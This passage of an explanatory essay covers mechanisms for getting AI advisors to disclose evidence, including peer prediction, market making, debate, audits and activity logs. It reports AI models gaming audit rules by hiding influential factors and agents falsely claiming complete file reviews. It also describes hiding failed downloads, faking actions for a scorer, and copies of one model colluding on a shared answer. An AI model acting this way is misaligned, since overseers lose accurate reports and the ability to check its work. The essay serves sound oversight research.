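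She can raise that reward by having another advisor read the same page. With AI advisors she controls who reads what, so she could give each page of the files to three advisors chosen at random, without telling them who the others are. A peer that has read page 4,112 is much more likely to mention the weld. This triples the reading, and it works only for evidence she can hand out, which excludes the unrecorded call that only one advisor had with the site manager.

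Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown preferred a simpler scheme. A trusted person occasionally grades an essay, the student's pay for grading that essay depends on agreement with the trusted grade, and the student earns a fixed amount for grading every other essay. They showed that this can give stronger incentives than a large class of peer prediction mechanisms while using fewer trusted grades. Similarly, Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule for forecasts keeps its incentives even if the overseer checks only a few answers, as long as each has some chance of being checked. If the engineer can find out the truth now and then, she probably shouldn't use peer prediction.

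Peer prediction also assumes that advisors care only about the payment, so Hossain and colleagues rejected it for use in a market where voters also trade.

### Copies of one model

The engineer may hire five AI advisors and get five copies of the same language model, which tend to read a document in the same way and make the same mistakes. This similarity raises the payments without making the reports more accurate. The problem rarely arises with human advisors.

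Suppose two copies run the durability analysis and always get the same result, right or wrong. Each copy still gets a "high" result 80% of the time when the alloy is better and 30% when it isn't. The table compares them with independent advisors under the three multi-task payments. It also includes two copies that ignore the analysis and answer "high" whenever the question has an even number of words, as half of the questions do.

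| How the two advisors answer | Agreement beyond chance | Mutual information (nats) | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "high" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honestly, with independent errors | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Honestly, with identical errors | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.245 |
| By counting words | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The multi-task mechanisms deter advisors from always saying "high". But advisors that count words score over twenty times as much mutual information as advisors that work honestly and independently. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume an advisor sees only the result of its analysis, when in practice it also sees the question. If one copy counts words, the other scores nothing by being honest, so counting words is also an equilibrium.

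People would have to meet to agree on a rule like that. Copies of one model might not need to, since a copy trying to predict its peer's answer can work out what it would do in the peer's place. The payments don't require the copies to intend to coordinate, and training that rewards agreement could gradually lead them to do so.

Self-resolving markets are also vulnerable to shared mistakes. Suppose three copies in a row get "high" because of the same mistake, and later advisors treat the results as independent. The forecast rises to 0.95, although one "high" result justifies only 0.73. The later advisors would then repeat a misleading report that they were supposed to correct.

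The engineer can use models from different developers and give them different documents. That should reduce shared errors, but models trained on much of the same text may still have many in common. She can also adapt the synopsis idea by asking the same model to write a report without seeing the files, then rewarding an advisor only for what its report adds to that one. Advisors would then gain nothing by counting words or repeating what the model says about every bridge. But two copies that misread the same inspection record in the same way would still be rewarded for confirming each other's mistake. To catch that, she needs a peer that reads the record differently, such as a human inspector or the engineer herself.

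## Letting the overseer's own judgement set the payment

The engineer can also read the advisor's evidence herself and pay what it was worth to her. Economists measure that worth by comparing the decision she makes after seeing the evidence with the one she would have made without it. If she has to give a probability and values it by the logarithmic score, the evidence is worth the improvement she expects in that score, given her beliefs after reading it.

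*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that any such scheme has to handle. To put it in terms of the bridge, suppose the engineer puts the chance of a hidden defect at 0.1, and the advisor has two inspection records. The first shows that a weld failed inspection, which raises the engineer's estimate to 0.4. The second shows that the weld later passed a repeat inspection, and someone who has seen both records should put the chance at 0.2.

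If the advisor shows only the failed inspection, the engineer values what she has seen at 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9), or 0.31 nats. If it shows both records, she values them at 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.04 nats. The advisor therefore earns seven times as much by hiding the repeat inspection as by showing it.

Payment by outcome has the opposite effect. The advisor knows that the chance of a defect is 0.2, so it expects a payment of 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.05 nats, for showing the failed inspection alone. This calculation uses Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's probabilities, but they do not make the comparison themselves.

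| What the advisor shows | Expected payment set by the engineer's judgement (nats) | Expected payment set by the outcome (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The failed inspection | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Both inspections | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The engineer can't base the payment on the outcome instead, because a hidden defect may not come to light for decades. Being more suspicious doesn't help her much either. In this example, a third of failed inspections are followed by a repeat inspection that the weld passes. The chance of a defect is 0.2 in those cases and 0.5 in the others, which averages out to 0.4 across all failed inspections. So 0.4 is already the right belief for someone who doesn't know whether a repeat inspection exists, but she still overpays whenever the advisor hides one that the weld passed.

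### Paying a model to change her mind

One remedy is to pay for the correction separately. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together:

1. A predictor forecasts what the overseer will believe about a question once she has seen everything relevant.
2. An adversary sees the forecast and writes a message, with evidence or an argument, that should move her as far from it as possible.
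3. The predictor reads the message and forecasts again. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing.
4. The predictor earns more the closer each of its forecasts was to her final belief. The adversary earns more the further each message moved the forecast.

In the bridge example, an untrained predictor might start at 0.1. The adversary shows the failed inspection, and the forecast rises to 0.4. The adversary's most profitable message is then the repeat inspection, which lowers the forecast to 0.2. With training, the predictor learns to forecast 0.2 from the start because it expects both records to be revealed.

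Hubinger compares the forecast to a market price. If a bet on a defect costs 0.40, a bet against one costs 0.60. A trader who holds the repeat inspection could buy the bet against a defect and then publish the record, which would raise the bet's value to 0.80. If the bet on a defect were priced at 0.20, the trader would have nothing to gain, because the bet against one would already cost 0.80. A price that has stopped moving therefore suggests that no trader has evidence that would change it.

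The adversary must be myopic, meaning it cares only about the payment for its current message. If it plans ahead, it may release evidence in tiny pieces to earn more in total. Paul Christiano had rejected a similar proposal by Katja Grace, called "How to buy a truth from a liar", for this reason. Hubinger thinks the myopia requirement is manageable because developers would only have to detect whether a model plans across several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

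Even if this works, the finished system gives the engineer no evidence. Hubinger plans to discard the adversary after training and keep only the predictor, which predicts what she would believe if she had seen the records. She could keep the adversary and read its messages, but if the predictor is perfect, no message earns the adversary any reward.

A commenter on Hubinger's post used coin tosses to show why this could disrupt the training. Suppose the question is how many of a large number of coins came up heads, and the overseer can look at only one coin at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads, so each coin moves her estimate by half a head. If the adversary reliably revealed every coin, the predictor would give the true count at once and the adversary would earn nothing. It earns more by sometimes revealing a random coin and otherwise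 staying silent. Hubinger replied that an adversary that considers its effect on the predictor is not myopic in the required sense. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce this kind of myopia.

Another commenter pointed out that the adversary's first message might persuade the overseer to stop reading. If the failed inspection came with a convincing warning that all later records were forgeries, the repeat inspection would no longer change her mind.

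Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with 16 language models, without training them. One copy of a model answered a question with a probability and its reasoning. A second copy, acting as the trader, wrote an argument to move that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again. They stopped after ten answers, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

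| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (commonsense) | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters gained 11 to 18 points on every test, while both of OpenAI's open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments and are still uncertain enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. But the gains in the table are relative to the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may come from having more chances to reason.

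These experiments tested accuracy rather than disclosure. Both copies had the same information, so the trader had no private evidence to reveal or withhold. It was also told to move the probability but received no payment for doing so. Gho and colleagues assumed both copies would act in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work.

### Reading evidence before buying it

Some advisors have evidence they won't show without payment, such as a supplier's private test results. The engineer can't tell what the results are worth until she has read them, and by then she no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox and trace it to work by Kenneth Arrow.

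A language model can get around the paradox because its operator can erase what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes the Information Bazaar, a simulated market built on this idea. A buyer's model posts a question and a budget, and sellers' models reply with the full text of relevant passages and a price for each. The buyer's model reads the most promising ones, buys those that are worth the price and forgets the rest.

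Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with 725 research papers and wrote 110 questions, each based on one passage that answered it. In a test with three passages on offer, they compared models that could read the text with models that saw only the titles. Reading the text made models more likely to buy the right passage and nothing else, by 18 percentage points for Llama 2, 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, GPT-4 also judged Llama 2's answers to be better for the same spending when Llama 2 could read before buying. When it couldn't, its answers stopped improving after it had spent about $50.

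They also offered the models two reworded copies of the same passage at the same price. GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided paying twice, but GPT-3.5 did so only when it first wrote out a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. These models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

Reading before buying doesn't solve the problem of the correcting fact. A model that has read only the record of the failed inspection will value it at 0.31 nats, just as the engineer would. In the Bazaar, the model can ask follow-up questions that might turn up the repeat inspection, but only after it has paid for the misleading record.

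Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the buyer's model return to the market before it pays. After reading the failed inspection, the model requests information to help it decide whether to buy that record, and another seller can offer the repeat inspection. The model can request help with that purchase too, and so on to a fixed depth.

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive protocol, everything the buyer's model has bought stays available for all later decisions. In a simpler version, each purchase informs only the decision that prompted it. Their example of the problem this causes is someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While the model is choosing which of these facts to buy, another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the model can use this fact only for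 that choice, the person never learns about boiling and has to settle for rice.

They proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can't expect to do better under any other protocol in which decisions rest only on purchased information. In hindsight, she could always have saved money by making the same decision without buying the information that led her to it. The proof assumes an ideal reasoner whose starting beliefs match the sellers'. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol but report no trials.

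The theorem also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the correction. Suppose a better forecast is worth $1,000 per nat to the engineer. The failed inspection looks worth $311 on its own, while both records together are worth $44. A rival that holds the repeat inspection has a reason to sell it, but an advisor with the only copies of both records can charge more by never mentioning the repeat.

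### Paying for each fact in light of all the others

With AI advisors, the engineer can create the rival herself by running another copy of the model on the same files. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use this in a second scheme, the marginal value mechanism, which generalizes market making to decisions of any kind:

1. The first copy submits evidence, and the overseer notes what she would now decide.
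2. Each later copy reads everything so far and can add to it. She notes her decision again each time.
3. The process ends when a copy expects to lose by adding anything.
4. Using all the evidence, she works out how much each submission improved or worsened her decision. She pays each copy that amount, minus the cost of the submission.

If the first copy shows only the failed inspection, a second copy can add the repeat inspection. The engineer's forecast ends at 0.2. Judged by that final forecast, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 made her forecast worse by 0.05 nats, and moving from 0.4 to 0.2 improved it by 0.09. Ignoring costs, the first copy loses 0.05, but it could have earned 0.04 by showing both records. It would expect the same payments if they depended on the outcome. For a probability, Srinivasan and colleagues use the same formula in their self-resolving market, but with the last advisor's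 forecast in place of the overseer's final belief.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that in equilibrium only the first copy submits anything. It chooses evidence that no later copy can profitably add to, given the replies an addition might draw. If several submissions meet this condition, it chooses the one that looks most valuable to the overseer. The first copy includes a correction because a later copy could otherwise make it.

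This depends on how much effort the correction takes. If the effort of finding and writing up the repeat inspection outweighs a reward of 0.09 nats for a later copy, no copy will do it, and the first copy can hide the record and collect 0.31 nats.

High costs can also keep an advisor from revealing good evidence. Suppose the engineer should strengthen a beam, and making the right choice is worth 1. A photograph of a crack supports strengthening it. A paint report, which is cheap to find, suggests that the crack is only in the coating. A core sample would show that the crack runs deep, but it costs 100. The first copy won't submit the photograph, because another copy would cite the paint report and no copy could afford to answer with the core sample. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this case and concede that their mechanism falls short of their goal of having the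 advisor give the information that is best given everything it knows. They hope to show that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not proved it.

The overseer also must not fix the number of copies in advance, since a fixed group could collude to raise its total pay. The chance that another copy might be added and expose them is supposed to prevent this. But as with peer prediction, copies of one model may all misread the same record, and then none of them will correct the error.

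### An opponent that supplies what the advisor left out

Debate gives the job of correcting the advisor to an opponent that gains whenever the advisor loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

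Their main example is about omissions. Two systems are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that the other side had left out. Similarly, an advisor that argued there was a defect and showed only the failed inspection would lose to an opponent that produced the repeat inspection.

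The judge still doesn't get all the evidence. Irving and colleagues want a debate to follow a single line of argument, so the traveller never hears that Bali has nicer beaches. They also note that once the systems have been trained, the overseer can take their opening answers and skip the debate, though an engineer who wants the evidence would still have to hold it.

When the evidence is a long argument, following a single line of it saves a lot of reading. Suppose an advisor and an opponent disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The advisor states the sum of each half, the opponent points to the half that is wrong, and they repeat this with that half. After about ten rounds, a single number is left for the judge to check. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that market making would need a number of messages proportional to the length of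 the list. Hubinger replied that the messages could cite the predictor's own forecasts for shorter lists, although the overseer would then have to trust answers that she could not check.

In an early test by Irving and colleagues, two systems saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a weak judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues stress the importance of the fact that the systems could not fake a pixel, since two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

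Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a mathematical version of debate in which each statement reveals one true fact. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the debate always reaches the truth, because either side can reveal all of them. With one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the bridge is safe only if all 20 welds are sound, each weld is equally likely to be sound or not, and each debater can show ten records. If all the welds are sound, the honest debater can prove this for only ten of them, while its opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten are all sound at 1 in 1,024, because the judge in the model ignores that the debaters chose what to show. A judge who considered why the opponent had not shown a bad weld would do better.

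A debater can also waste its opponent's turns by revealing facts that the opponent must answer with others. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, one debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and the other must use a turn to reveal the fix. A dishonest debater with several failed inspections to cite could make its opponent use up turns citing repeat inspections, which would keep more important evidence out of the debate.

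A debater can also be selective with evidence without endangering the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose the one that also serves another aim. In the formal debate they analysed, the opponent challenges inaccurate probabilities, but errors too small to lose the debate could still convey information about an unrelated question, and that information added up over many rounds. Their concern was debaters leaking information, but debaters could use the same freedom to withhold it. Two systems could settle the question about the defect correctly and never mention that the steel will be late, because neither needs that fact to win.

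### When the opponent does not have the evidence

In the pixel test and in Kovařík and Carey's model, both debaters know everything relevant. But if only the advisor has the repeat inspection, the opponent can't produce it.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, examined this difference while working on the reverse problem of checking an AI system's claim without seeing its confidential evidence. If both debaters have the evidence, it can't stay secret because either one can send it to the judge, which helps the engineer. If only one has it, the opponent and the judge can be treated as a single checker, so the debate becomes an exchange between one advisor and one overseer.

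They also proved that for some claims, no reliable procedure can convince a checker without revealing the evidence. A simplified example is the claim that some molecule passes a long list of laboratory tests. The checker can confirm this only by testing the molecule, so it has to know which molecule it is. An advisor that makes such a claim to a careful overseer therefore has to reveal the evidence for it, but this gives the advisor no reason to reveal evidence against it.

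The advisor can get around the result if the laboratory digitally signs each test result. The advisor can then prove that it holds signed results supporting its claim without showing them. An engineer who wants to read the results should therefore make payment conditional on seeing them.

Several experiments have given debaters a text that the judge could not see, a setup that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls information-asymmetric debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and notes that debate can beat consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer without an opponent. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from the debaters finding relevant passages. This complicates research on whether debate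 improves a judge's reasoning, but it is encouraging for the engineer, because finding the relevant pages is much of what she wants from an advisor.

But a judge can reach the right answer without seeing everything that matters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters and a text hidden from the judge, acknowledges that it did not show that debate brings out everything the debaters know. Both debaters could read the text, so the experiment also can't show what happens when only one of them has the crucial evidence.

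Recent experiments without hidden information have had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model proposed an answer and a weaker one judged it. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not improve, the judges checked much less after seeing a critique and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate.

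*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds that the judge matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more positive about debate as a training method, but its evidence is about judges' accuracy, not how much the debaters disclosed.

In the bridge example, the engineer can pay to run another model as an opponent, give it the same 9,000 pages, and then open the records it cites. The opponent still can't cite information that only the advisor has, such as what the site manager said on the unrecorded call.

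## Checking what was disclosed and finding what was left out

Payments can encourage disclosure, but the engineer still has to check whether the submitted evidence is real and relevant, and whether the advisor left anything out.

Checking submitted evidence is easier than finding what was left out. If an advisor cites a page showing a failed weld inspection, the user can read the page, look up the inspection number in the laboratory's own register, and ask a welder whether the failure matters. Evidence markets assign this checking to a judge model and let advisors stake money to dispute its decisions.

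Even a careful reading of an advisor's report won't show what it left out. Suppose one advisor found a failed weld inspection and hid it, while another searched the files of a bridge on which every weld passed. Both report only the steel delivery date. Their reports are identical, so any score calculated from the report alone must be the same for both. To tell them apart, an engineer needs something from outside the report, such as the files, a record of what the advisor opened, or a document she knows it saw.

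Language models are poor at noticing omissions, even when they have the source material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took complete notes on medical consultations, removed one fact from 293 of them, and added or altered one in 202 others. They then gave the notes and the consultation transcripts to eight kinds of judge model. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from the correct versions, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

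Rewording the instructions and combining several judges' votes did not help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. The engineer could use the same method on the contractor's files, but at these rates she would still miss most omissions.

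### Auditing the reasons an advisor gives

The engineer can test what an advisor says about its reasons by removing a fact and running the advisor again, but she can't afford to do that for every fact in 9,000 pages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed how she should choose which facts to test. They describe a game between a model and a verifier:

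1. The verifier divides the input into factors, such as paragraphs or numbers, and announces how it will choose which ones to audit.
2. The model answers the question and reports an importance p between 0 and 1 for each factor.
3. The verifier replaces each audited factor several times, three by default, and leaves the rest of the input alone. It records the fraction of replacements that change the answer.
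4. For each audited factor, the model loses the squared difference between p and that fraction, as under the Brier score. It loses nothing on the other factors.

A factor's true influence, d, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. With three replacements, the expected loss on an audited factor is (p − d)² + d(1 − d)/3. The second term is noise from the small number of replacements, and the model can't reduce it. If the report has no effect on which factors the verifier audits, the model does best by reporting p = d.

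Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hiring question. Candidate A is a 28-year-old white man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications, and the model predicts that A will get it. Making A an Asian woman does not change the answer, but removing the punctuality requirement does.

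Suppose the verifier can afford one audit and chooses the factor with a probability proportional to its reported importance:

| Factor | Reported importance | True influence | Loss if audited | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 35% |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 45% |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
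| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 15% |

The model's expected loss from this report is 0.25. If it reports zero for everything, the verifier audits nothing and the model loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rational model would stay silent. But in this example an honest report would also lose nothing, because there is no noise when every influence is 0 or 1. Silence is strictly better than honesty when a factor changes the answer only some of the time. For example, if the job requirements and the wording each had an influence of 0.5, the expected loss from an honest report would be 0.083.

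To discourage the model from leaving factors out, the verifier could add a bonus for each audited factor that the model reported as having some importance, but this also rewards reporting factors that had no effect. With a bonus of 0.25, reporting 0.3 for an irrelevant factor scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if the verifier audits it, while truthfully reporting zero scores nothing. Zhang and colleagues give a version of the hiring example in which the model reports an importance of about 0.39 for both identity and qualifications, though neither affects its answer.

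The formula also allows a worse report, in which the model gives one irrelevant factor an importance of 0.01 and all the others zero. The audit would then always check that factor, and the model would collect almost the whole bonus while hiding everything that mattered.

One solution is to reserve a share of the audits, called a floor, and spread it evenly over all factors, whatever the model reports. The remaining audits still go to factors according to their reported importance. The table gives the expected loss from one audit when two of five factors matter equally and the other three don't matter.

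| Share of audits independent of the report | Honest, influence 0.9 | Silent, influence 0.9 | Honest, influence 0.5 | Silent, influence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.336 | 0.033 | 0.133 |

An advisor does better by being honest than by staying silent when the floor, multiplied by the average of d² over all factors, exceeds the remaining share multiplied by the average noise, weighted by influence. Zhang and colleagues call the necessary floor small and recommend 10%. That is enough when the influence is 0.9, where the threshold is about 8.5%, but not when the influence is 0.5, where the threshold is about 45%. Using thirty replacements per factor instead of three would lower the 45% threshold to about 8%, but each audit would take ten times as much work.

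### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. They first asked for honest reports and scored them from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Benchmark | Factors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several texts) | Paragraphs | 0.783 |
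| BBQ (social bias) | Details such as identity and behaviour | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | Supporting facts | 0.458 |

In one BBQ problem, Helen did badly on the mathematics part of a job interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at mathematics and rated the importance of identity as zero, but its answer changed when the verifier altered the candidates' identities. Some wrong reports look more like a model's poor ability to identify what affects its answers. On a HotpotQA problem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named one of ten paragraphs as important, although changing any of them altered its answer.

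Zhang and colleagues then calculated the most profitable reports from the influences measured in these tests. Under proportional auditing, these reports gave zero importance to 36.9% of factors that did have an influence, as a share of all factors. The other 63.1% counted as honest, but most were probably irrelevant factors correctly reported as zero. With the bonus added, exactly 63.1% of factors had their importance overstated. Reports were 100% honest when the audits did not depend on them, and about 98% honest with a 10% floor.

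The real models also chose from a menu of reports that included an honest one and one that set every importance to zero. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, they nearly always chose the all-zero report under proportional auditing and the honest report under independent auditing. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even where it had the highest expected reward.

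Picking the largest number from a menu is weak evidence of whether a model would game an audit unprompted. But a model doesn't have to understand the rule to learn from it, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward. In a longer game of 20 rounds with a running score, the models hid more under proportional auditing. The difference appeared early in the two strongest models and persisted. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

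The method can miss evidence that appears in more than one file. If the bridge's failed weld appears in both an inspection report and an email, removing either one may leave the advisor's answer unchanged, so both would seem to have no influence. The engineer would have to remove them together, which requires her to know that they report the same fact. She also can't remove something that was never in the files, such as the unrecorded call with the site manager.

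### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the advisor gains 5 by withholding the failed inspection, and the engineer's audits would expose the omission 10% of the time. If the advisor keeps the 5 even when caught, the penalty must exceed 5/0.1 = 50 to deter withholding. If the engineer also takes back the 5, a penalty above 45 is enough. The 10% depends on how often she audits and how good the audits are. She could reach it by auditing one report in five with a check that catches half of all omissions.

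False alarms raise the necessary penalty because honest advisors sometimes incur it too. Suppose the engineer checks every report and gets the same error rates as Fox and colleagues. With the check that catches 36.9% of omissions, the penalty must exceed 5/(0.369 − 0.062), or 16.3, and an honest advisor loses about 1.0 per report. The check that catches 24.6% requires a penalty above 22.8 but is better for honest advisors, who lose only about 0.6 per report.

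Where large penalties are impractical, she can also reward advisors that pass an audit. If she audits 10% of reports and never makes a mistake, a penalty of 20 and a reward of 30 deter withholding as well as a penalty of 50. She would give out an average of 3 in rewards per honest report.

Economists have studied when checks like these are worth making, under the name "costly verification." Using the report is sometimes better than ignoring it. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) models a principal who decides whether to adopt a new policy after hearing from people with private information. The principal's best rule is to verify every report that changes the decision. This works because the checks are exact, so an honest person loses nothing by being checked. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the checks are noisy, so honest people do lose something.

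In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), a principal divides a good among people who all want as much as possible, but the principal can audit only some of them. The best rule combines random audits, aimed at particular reports, with changes to how much people receive.

Random audits also require the engineer to carry them out as promised. If the penalty deters every advisor, her audits will find nothing and she will be tempted to stop. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that an audit is no longer worth doing once the report is in, and that it is hard to check whether someone is following a random policy. The engineer could have software choose which reports to audit, and she could show the advisors a log of completed audits.

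Badly designed penalties can reduce disclosure. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied a seller who must pay the buyer damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of discovery makes the seller disclose less often. An earlier draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), sets out the model behind this result.

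Suppose the asset sells for 100 if the seller says nothing and 80 if the seller discloses the estimate. With a 10% chance of discovery and damages of three times the overpayment, a seller who hides the estimate gains 20 and expects to pay only 6 in damages. Buyers also expect some compensation if the seller hid bad news, so they will pay more for an asset with no disclosure, which gives more sellers a reason to stay silent. The engineer can avoid this by making the expected penalty larger than the gain from withholding. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later model in which sellers disclose very bad news because hiding it threatens their reputation.

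A penalty large enough to stop an advisor from hiding evidence can also discourage it from looking for evidence. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2016), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that can search for information about its product and then hide what it finds. Stricter enforcement reduces both hiding and searching, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting and set fines below the maximum. An AI advisor could likewise avoid a penalty for withholding weld inspections by never opening the folder that contains them.

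### Comparing the report with the log

To catch that, the engineer can compare the report with a log of the files the advisor opened and the searches it ran. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this for 12 models on five tasks, such as checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. They asked each model to review a set of files and report how it had done so. The files fitted within every model's memory limits, and a file counted as read if the model saw one line unique to that file.

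The models missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the model falsely claimed a full review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so rates on ordinary tasks may be lower.

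When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models covered more files but did not report more honestly. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

The log can reveal problems other than unread files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents files that were incomplete or failed to download. Most agents usually hid failed downloads from the user, and many switched to other sources without saying so.

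The engineer's own system should record the log, because an advisor might tamper with a log it can edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident where agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

A log shows that the advisor opened page 4,112, but not whether it noticed the failed weld or understood why it mattered. The engineer could have another model read the pages the advisor opened but did not cite. This would take much less time than reading all 9,000 pages, and would miss only what neither model recognised as important.

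### Planting evidence

She can measure disclosure more directly by adding a document to a copy of the files and seeing whether the advisor reports it. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each of their tasks. To check that a defect was a fair test, they confirmed that a model reported it when given only the relevant files, and did not report it after they removed the defect.

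| What the agent read and said | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but the user knew not to rely on their reviews. Across all runs, when agents had read all the lines needed to identify a defect, they reported it 83.2% of the time. They left out about one in six, but the test can't show whether they hid those defects or failed to recognise them.

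The same idea applies to influences on an advisor's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different way of classifying the reasoning gave an average of 82.6%, so the result depends a good deal on who or what judges the reasoning.

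An overseer also needs runs without a plant, to measure how often her test registers a disclosure that never happened. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) included 1,520 such runs when testing whether eight models' reasoning revealed planted instructions. She also needs enough plants to estimate the disclosure rate precisely. If an advisor discloses 45 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

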